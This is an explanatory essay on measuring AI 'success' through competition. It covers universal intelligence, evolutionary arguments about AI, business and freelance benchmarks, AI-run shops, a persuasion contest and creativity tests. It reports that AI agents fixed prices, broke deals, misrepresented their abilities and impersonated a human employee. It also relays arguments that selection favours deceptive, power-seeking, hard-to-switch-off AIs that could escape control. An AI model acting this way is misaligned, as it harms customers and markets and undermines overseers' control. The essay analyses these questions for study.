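The standard also counts some highly intelligent people as failures, such as Isaac Newton, who left no descendants. Hutter notes that among people today, intelligence correlates with power and economic success but also with having fewer children. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but that few men feel any urge to. He contrasts most modern couples with the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average, according to a 1953 study.

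A machine might also be extremely able but have no tendency to persist. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence people design rather than evolve will end up this way. His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle and scores 100 points minus the number of moves. The best solution takes two moves and scores 98. But if the program can rewrite its own scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without moving a block, and then it has no reason to do anything. Evolution would weed out machines like this and leave those that kept going.

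Menezes's conclusion depends on how the machine evaluates the rewrite. It will make the change if its goal is the highest number, but not if its goal is to put the blocks in order, because the new rule leaves them scrambled. His distinction between ability and persistence still holds, since a machine could solve every problem we gave it and do nothing to stop us from switching it off.

Hutter limits his conclusion to worlds that evolutionary pressure has shaped. He thinks we would have to define intelligence quite differently in a world with only one inhabitant, or under a single world government strong enough to stop agents from fighting over resources.

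### Success in every environment

Bacteria do well in the conditions that suit them and can do almost nothing else. Hutter's remedy is therefore to require success across a wide range of environments. This is the idea behind the universal intelligence measure, which he and Legg set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In its usual form, the formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

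- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. A person pushing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent too.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of the agent's next observation and next reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
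- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, a number between 0 and 1.

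Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the prizes shrink from round to round so that a perfect guesser would collect 1 in total, a player who always guesses one can expect 0.5 and a player who always guesses two can expect 0.25. Biased coins would make a different environment. A player that keeps count of the results and adjusts its guess to match will do well in both environments, and this flexibility raises its overall score.

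Hutter claims that the measure implicitly captures most or all traits of rational intelligence, including creativity. This is plausible for finding new solutions to problems, because some environments reward only solutions that no simple routine would find. But the claim is not plausible for human-style creativity, because the measure depends only on the agent's actions. An agent that writes from experience gets the same score as one that produces the same words by some other process.

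Even the quality of the imaginary machine's novels may hardly affect its score. An environment in which readers reward good novels has to include the readers, and a program that describes human readers is presumably very long, so that environment gets very little weight. Investment funds, suppliers and governments are complicated too, so the machine would also gain almost nothing for beating them. The measure therefore avoids the problem with bacteria by giving almost no weight to most of what people and machines compete over.

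Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simple environments by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One difficulty is that the principle is advice for an agent that has to guess which world it is in. It doesn't obviously follow that a test of intelligence should give most of its weight to simple worlds, especially when we want to know how the agent will do in ours.

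The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while agent B does the reverse. If A's best environment takes 10 bits to describe and B's takes 12, A scores almost three times as much as B on the pair. In a language where the lengths are swapped, B wins by the same margin, and nothing about the agents determines which language we should use.

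Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as computable only in the limit, which means a computer can keep improving its estimate but never finish. This makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is also incomputable, so no real machine could implement it.

### What is doing the competing

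A competitor's share depends on what we count. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and their history shows how much this choice matters. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but users left it for faster and safer browsers. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and now promotes Edge, a browser it built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Internet Explorer died out as a product, but Microsoft survived as a firm, and Chrome's code spread into its rival's browser.

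AI presents the same choice, here between a single model and a line of models such as OpenAI's GPT series. A single model is a file, which its developer can copy a million times or delete. A line can flourish while every individual model in it goes out of use. The line is closer to what biologists would follow, since they expect individuals to die and ask what the next generation inherits. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies constantly borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines together, so we can't always say which line a winning model descends from.

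We could also count firms, or people together with the AI they use. Suppose the machine-run holdings in the table belong to human shareholders, who can dismiss the machines whenever they like. People then still own 100% of everything in year 60, but they make the decisions for only 1% of it. If we count by ownership, people with machines have outcompeted people without them, much as clothing companies with industrial looms outcompeted those with manual ones. Machines have outcompeted people only if we count by who makes the decisions.

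The right count depends on whether the shareholders could take back control. If switching off its machines would bankrupt a firm within a week, its owners have the right to switch them off but no practical way to use it. A definition of success that refers to control should therefore consider what would happen if the owners' goals conflicted with the machine's.

### Wild and domesticated machines

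This treats AI systems as competitors in an evolutionary process, and philosophers disagree about whether that is accurate. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that the process will favour selfish ones. He argues that companies under pressure from rivals will give AIs more work and less supervision, because people are slow and expensive. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will sometimes win business that the first cannot, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also stay in use longer than one that is easy to replace. New versions may eventually appear within minutes, so a great many rounds of copying could happen in one human lifetime. He expects this process to make deceptive and power-seeking AIs common,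 even though nobody wanted them.

By "selfish" he means that an AI behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, even if it has no selfish intentions. An AI that takes over somebody's job can be selfish in this sense even if it has no concept of a human being. This definition is so broad that AIs that displace people will almost automatically count as selfish. The claim that they will also lie and seek power doesn't follow from the definition, so it needs evidence.

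Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but observe that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, pups resemble their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, because people were likely to kill a dog that bit them or keep it from breeding. Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that criterion today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in a broad sense that includes breeding when he shows that AIs will undergo it, and in a narrow sense that includes only blind selection when he concludes that they will be selfish.

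They don't claim that domesticated machines are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the AIs that are best at killing.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix, where he argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not useful here because the people doing the selecting are under pressure themselves. A manager who picks the more ruthless AI to keep the company alive lacks a dog breeder's freedom to choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

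Selection by people depends heavily on what they can see. Plane crashes are widely reported, and a breeder knows when a dog has bitten someone. A company may not know that its AI has deceived a customer, and it may know even less about what the AI would do with more freedom. Boudry and Friederich quote a remark by Darwin that supports Hendrycks here: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". If an AI that only appears honest earns as much profit as an honest one, customers will select for the appearance of honesty.

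Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI which hides its selfishness from its makers must already be selfish, so selection does not account for where the selfishness came from. They add that a truly Darwinian process would require each generation to be slightly more deceptive than the last without the designers ever noticing and correcting it, and that they know of no good reason to expect this. Their first point is less damaging than it looks, because selection can act on a variation whatever its origin. A small amount of deceptiveness that arose by accident in training would be enough. Their second point can be tested, since it depends on how good developers are at detecting deception.

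Both sides think it could be very dangerous if AIs escaped human control and copied themselves, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Such AIs would compete for computing power and money as wild animals compete for food. Boudry returned to the subject in a 2026 piece, cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), whose subtitle describes evolvable AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat". *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also treats human control as something that may be temporary. In its model, AI programs design their own successors, but people decide which lines of programs receive computing power, at least at first.

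Domestication reveals another problem with judging machines by their numbers. According to Boudry and Friederich, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on earth. Cattle are therefore among the most successful large animals ever, but they owe that success to farmers, who also decide when to slaughter them. Copies of an AI model could likewise fill every data centre in the world because people found the model useful. To count as outcompeting people rather than just being popular with them, a machine would need some control over its own copying or over the resources it requires.

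### Experiments with evolving agents

Developers already use selection to develop AI agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes methods that keep many variants of an agent, change or combine them, and let them compete. The developer usually specifies what counts as doing well. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if a market did the selecting instead.

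Researchers set up populations of 20 agents and had them do sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Every agent ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in its system prompt, or standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a short piece of text) they produced. The researchers replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. They never told the agents about the rules, the fines or the possibility of bankruptcy, and the agents had no memory.

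Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where errors were expensive, and fell from 37% to 10% in the one where text was expensive. It fell even though wrong answers earned no reward, because the model gets sums right more often when it writes out its working, and prompts that discouraged working saved money and spread. In eight of the ten runs of this second market, every agent alive at the end was descended from a single founder. Even then, the average agent was spending about 160 units a round to earn 100, so the winners were only losing money more slowly than the losers.

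Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that could be chance, but it might mean that the rewriting itself tends to produce more careful prompts. This could explain some of the improvement in the first market, but not the collapse in the second.

These were toy markets, and the researchers did all the copying, so the agents were domesticated. The results still bear on Hutter's expectation that competition will make agents more and more intelligent, until they come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows. He assumed that each agent would have a growing supply of computing power. When thinking costs more than it earns, the fitter agent can be the one that thinks less, and in the second market the agents that outcompeted the rest were worse at their only task. The results also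 show how much depends on which unit we count as competing. The competition was between prompts, and someone who counted models would have missed it, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 100% of both markets throughout.

The evidence on selfishness is mixed. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. As Hendrycks would expect, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents could give resources to one another, and the more successful half of each generation passed advice to the next. Under the same rules, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over ten generations and agents built on GPT-4o less so.

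In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) gives a reason to expect AIs to cooperate. He imagines two pairs of foragers whose luck varies from day to day. The pair who share their large hauls survive their bad days, while the pair who don't share eventually starve. Foragers who already have plenty lose little by sharing, because more food would benefit them little. Vallstrom thinks the same pressure would apply to very advanced AIs. But his foragers share with partners who can return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that people will have much to offer advanced AIs. If he is right, the AIs might cooperate with one another and still displace us.

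How well AIs fit human interests early on may also differ considerably from the fit that selection eventually sustains, because the type of AI with the highest long-run growth takes time to become established. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a simulation of this process, in which six types of AI start out equally common and compete for 200 AI generations. How long the process takes in human terms depends on how many AI generations pass in one human generation.

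## Judging success in markets and contests

Shares of the world's resources change over decades, and nobody can rerun history to see how people would have done without AI. Several people have therefore proposed quicker tests, in which a machine has to earn a specified sum of money or do a specified amount of paid work. Researchers have tried parts of these tests by letting AI agents run shops, and one large study had AI compete directly against professional persuaders.

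### Four tests and what would pass them

In *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a test in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to find a product that people want, get a manufacturer to produce it, negotiate the contracts and run the advertising. People could still open the bank account and sign documents, but the AI would do the rest. Few shopkeepers could do this, so an AI that failed might still be better at business than most people.

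The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a larger sum in an interview released on 22 March 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). He asked how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and suggested five, ten, fifteen or twenty years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," but added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent creating a simple web service that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before it went out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

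Huang said only that an agent might pass the test, and he didn't name a company that had. His example also passes only on a generous reading. Two billion customers paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion, but Fridman asked for a company worth that much, and investors would pay little for one they expected to close next month.

Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), points out in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Fridman's test also leaves out most of what people usually mean by AGI. Shortly before the interview, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that a machine should at least match the median adult in ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. A machine could build the company Fridman describes and still fall short in several of these faculties.

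A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to the technology publication The Information, whose report Kahn summarises. The definition mattered because Microsoft was OpenAI's preferred commercial partner for every model up to AGI, but not for AGI itself. Kahn reports that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, burned through $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (not profit) was near $70 billion.

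This test requires far more money than Fridman's, but the AI itself has to do much less. The technology would qualify even if people at OpenAI did all the planning, selling and negotiating.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying a sum of money. This is the strictest of the four because it requires breadth as well as autonomy. A machine that made billions from a single web service could meet Fridman's standard but not OpenAI's if it couldn't teach, nurse or mend a roof.

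The charter doesn't explain how to measure "most". If office work took up 40% of a country's working hours but earned 60% of its wages, a machine that outperformed people at all office work, and at nothing else, would be better than people at most valuable work measured by wages, but not by hours.

Prices also change when machines enter a market. Observatories and insurance companies once paid people to do arithmetic, but machines now do it so cheaply that nobody could make a living from it. If "economically valuable" means whatever people currently earn money for, each task that machines take over may stop counting, and machines might never reach "most" however capable they became. Fixing the list of jobs at a particular date would avoid this.

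### What can corrupt a market test

Making money takes little intelligence if you start with enough of it. Someone who puts $100 million into bonds paying 4% collects $4 million a year without making another decision, which is several times what a machine must make to pass Suleyman's test. We can't learn anything about a machine from its profits unless we know what someone else would have earned with the same capital. Suleyman mostly solves this problem by fixing the starting amount. The other three tests don't limit how much the machine or its owner can start with.

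Subsidy has a similar effect. A seller that charges less than its costs can take customers from better rivals for as long as somebody covers the losses. OpenAI's investors covered its losses in 2025, so its sales that year were higher than they would have been at prices that covered all its costs.

Luck matters most when one success is enough to pass a test. Suppose 100,000 agents each launch a web service, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of a huge hit. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. Newspapers would cover the winner, and few people would hear about the others. We could tell luck from skill by counting the failures or by waiting to see whether the winner keeps its customers, but we lose the second check if we accept Huang's qualification.

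Human help is easy to overlook, partly because the law requires some of it. An AI agent can't own a company or sign a lease in its own name, so people are involved in every business it runs, and outsiders may not know how much they do. The same legal limits can make an AI look less capable than it is, since one that could run a bar well would earn nothing if it couldn't get a licence.

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to credit a model with its maker's revenue. When a law firm subscribes to a chatbot, the money goes to a company whose engineers, salespeople, lawyers and data centres all helped to earn it. We don't credit a pill with business skill when it earns a drug company billions. The OpenAI and Microsoft clause encourages people to make this mistake with AI models.

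It therefore helps to ask who made the decisions. If people decide what to offer, at what price and to whom, the machine is a product they are selling. A machine competes when it makes those decisions or does the work itself, and the result depends on whether it did better than its rivals. A product can still displace workers. If the law firm dismisses two assistants because the chatbot drafts contracts well enough, the chatbot has displaced them, even though it owns nothing and made none of the decisions.

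### Running a shop

The longest-running experiments in which AI agents make the decisions involve vending machines. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or send the wrong goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

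In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The two Claude scores are so close, and vary so much between runs, that their order could easily be due to chance. Astra ended with 31 times its $500 stake, well beyond the tenfold return Suleyman asks for, but his test starts with $100,000, which is much harder to multiply.

People could apparently still do better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Most people would presumably earn less. The best model's score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, though the rate could change.

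The models have improved a lot since the early runs. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model couldn't stock its machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced by email that the business had closed, and then sent emergency messages complaining that it still had to pay fees. According to Andon Labs, the best models now work steadily through the whole year and either negotiate persistently or find cheaper suppliers.

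*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents in a harder simulation, where they manage a network of machines that share a warehouse and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for controlling stock. A definition based on success would rank the program above those four agents, although nobody would call it intelligent.

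Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

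These agents competed only with other machines. Some of their profits would also be hard to keep outside a simulation, since price-fixing is illegal in the United States.

Real customers have been more difficult. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper an AI manager and added tools such as payment links, so it could collect payment before placing an order. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the business became profitable and expanded to New York and London.

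This is the best result so far for an AI running a real business, but the shop's customers worked for the company that built the AI and had an interest in the experiment. An AI running a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* did much worse. It started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the reporters persuaded it to give away its stock until it went broke. Sales figures alone would not reveal such a failure, because anyone can sell a great deal by charging too little. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) sensibly labels the $14,000 taken by its seven real machines as "total sales (not profits)".

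The nearest thing to Suleyman's test is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 with the same stake of $100,000. Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and decor, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. In May the shop's costs were about $14,300 a month and its revenue was $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September only $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate report cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). To pass Suleyman's test, Luna would have had to turn the $100,000 into $1 million in about the same time.

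It is hard to say how much of this was Luna's fault. The rent is $7,500 a month, about as much as the shop takes in, and a person selling candles and board games there might have lost money too. Andon Labs didn't give another $100,000 to a human shopkeeper for comparison, and its founders never expected to make much money.

It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. A founder says in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) that people helped with the lease and permits. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

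The company's café in Stockholm ran into the legal limits more directly. Mona, the agent in charge, impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, reasoning that officials would give priority to a human. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. Observer reports that the café took in about $1,068 in its first week.

In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering its software, under the name Pion, to people who want an AI to run their organisations. If Pion makes the company rich, the money will have come from selling the software, which could happen even if every shop Pion runs loses money.

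### Doing paid work

Freelance work allows a closer comparison with people because a client can give the same job to a person or a machine. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at the time, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. That result predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't describe today's agents.

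AI models scored much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, from the autumn of 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a figure of about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

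The two results are compatible because they measure different things. GDPval's tasks come with a clear brief and most of the material needed, and a tie counts in the AI's favour. A freelance project usually takes longer and has many parts, and one bad part can make the whole project unusable. If failures are independent, a system that does each part acceptably 70% of the time will complete a ten-part project acceptably only about 3% of the time.

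GDPval comes closest to testing the standard in OpenAI's charter, but it covers only work that people do at a computer, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish that an AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Neither study involved a real sale, so the results show how good the work is but not who would get the job.

An AI that outperforms people at a task may even create more work for them. Huang told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman around 2019 or 2020 and that every radiology platform now uses it. Yet he said the number of radiologists has grown, because hospitals that read scans faster can treat more patients. Huang sells the chips these systems run on and gave no figures. But if he is right, radiology software has been a very successful product without outcompeting radiologists.

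### A contest of persuasion

AI's clearest victory over people comes from a persuasion contest rather than a market. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

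The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research. They also competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The AI persuaders were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

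| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how the researchers had instructed it, and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 laypeople and debaters, and none was higher than the AI's average.

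The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so part of the AI's advantage may come from making more claims, whether or not they are true.

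Someone who sees persuasion as a skill may regard the slowed-down contest as the fair one and call the result a draw. If we define superhuman by success, there is no reason to slow the machine down, because voters and donors respond to the messages they receive, and a campaign with a fast writer would be foolish to slow it down.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the advantage extended to donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

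Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. The conversations were typed exchanges between strangers, one of whom was paid to take part in a study, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

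Even so, this contest avoids most of the problems with the market tests. Both sides had the same task and the same pool of listeners, the AI wrote its own messages, and with thousands of conversations, luck is unlikely to explain the result. The contest shows an AI outcompeting people at one kind of work. However, the AI kept none of the donations, which went to Save the Children, and if a political party used the same model to win an election, the party would take office. Hackenburg and colleagues add that where both parties have equally good AI, influence could pass to the companies that supply it, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

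## Testing for human-style creativity

The imaginary machine fails at art because nobody values its novels or paintings. Researchers have tested whether real AI systems have the same weakness by giving them the creativity tests psychologists give people, showing their work to readers who didn't know who made it, checking how often the systems repeat one another, and setting them unsolved problems. The results differ so much between tests that a single verdict on "AI creativity" would be misleading.

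### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task asks people to list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the first seven valid words. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with, and measures the distance between every pair:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is close to 1 for words that appear in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words, so a pair with a similarity of 0.2 has a distance of 80. "Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is the average of their distances, usually between 50 and 100. Psychologists use the task because people who do well on it also tend to do well on longer tests of creative thinking.

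*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, each given the task 500 times, with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. (Bengio, whom Vallor challenged about the word "superhuman", is a co-author.) OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly equalled it. In a wider comparison with models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person. None matched the average of the higher-scoring half of people, and the top tenth of people scored higher still.

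GPT-4 did better when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. It then averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of people. It could do this and still score below the average of the top half of people, because in a bell-shaped distribution that average is higher than about 79% of all scores.

Building bigger models may not close the gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The same happened when they wrote film plot summaries.

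A high score also means less for a computer than for a person. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models scored higher than the random lists. The task measures only how far apart the words are in meaning, but a creative idea also has to suit its purpose. This matters less for people, who have to think of the distant words themselves, whereas software can pick words at random.

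Nakajima and colleagues therefore devised a version with a cue word, such as "unity". The model has to list words that relate to the cue but differ from one another. Small models often did best, while more advanced ones chose words that suited the cue better but were less novel. Nakajima and colleagues suspect the training that makes answers more appropriate also makes them less creative.

People's scores on creativity tests depend on how hard they try. In the Alternate Uses Task, people think of new uses for everyday objects, such as a brick. An earlier study found that chatbots beat people at this, both on average and when researchers compared only the best ideas. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* describes a repeat of that study in which people got better instructions and more time. The chatbots still had the higher average, but their best ideas no longer scored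 significantly higher than people's best. Those chatbots are now old, but people who hurry through an online test are still a weak comparison for newer ones.

### Judging work without knowing who made it

In blind judgements, readers and viewers decide whether they would want to read or look at what a machine makes, which psychological tests don't show.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked language models and writers with degrees in creative writing to imitate famous authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight of these writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better of two passages, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work.

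At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, but general readers chose the AI passages for quality 50 to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of one author at a time. After this training, trained writers had an estimated 58% chance of preferring the AI passage for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. The median cost was $81 per author. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the later ones.

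So the experts' preference for human writing depended on how the researchers had prepared the model, and it disappeared with models from 2024. But each retrained model was imitating a voice that an author had spent a career developing. The human competitors were imitating the same authors, so the contest was a fair test of imitation, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could develop its own voice. A 450-word passage also doesn't show whether a model could write a good novel.

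A *New York Times* quiz had a similar limitation. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, readers compared passages by famous authors with versions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written after seeing the originals. They split evenly over an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, but McCarthy had written his version from scratch. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Max Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment". He still thinks most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and would probably say it reads better, which he attributes to people preferring bad art.

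Educated readers can also struggle to tell a model's poetry from a person's. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read six poems, three by established poets and three by a language model. They judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's to be human, so they could have been guessing.

People are slightly better at identifying pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and the median person classified 60% correctly. The two pictures that people most often chose as their favourite were AI-generated. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-generated favourite. The AI-generated pictures came from people who make AI art, so human taste had already played a part in choosing them.

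Respondents tended to think that people had made the pictures they liked. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while 54.6% of the other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made. This pattern held for all 50 pictures, including the AI-generated ones. Chen and colleagues can't tell from the data whether people enjoy a picture more if they believe a person made it, or whether they take their enjoyment as evidence of a human artist. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found a similar pattern among Czech readers, who gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, although the AI poems did as well as the human ones or better.

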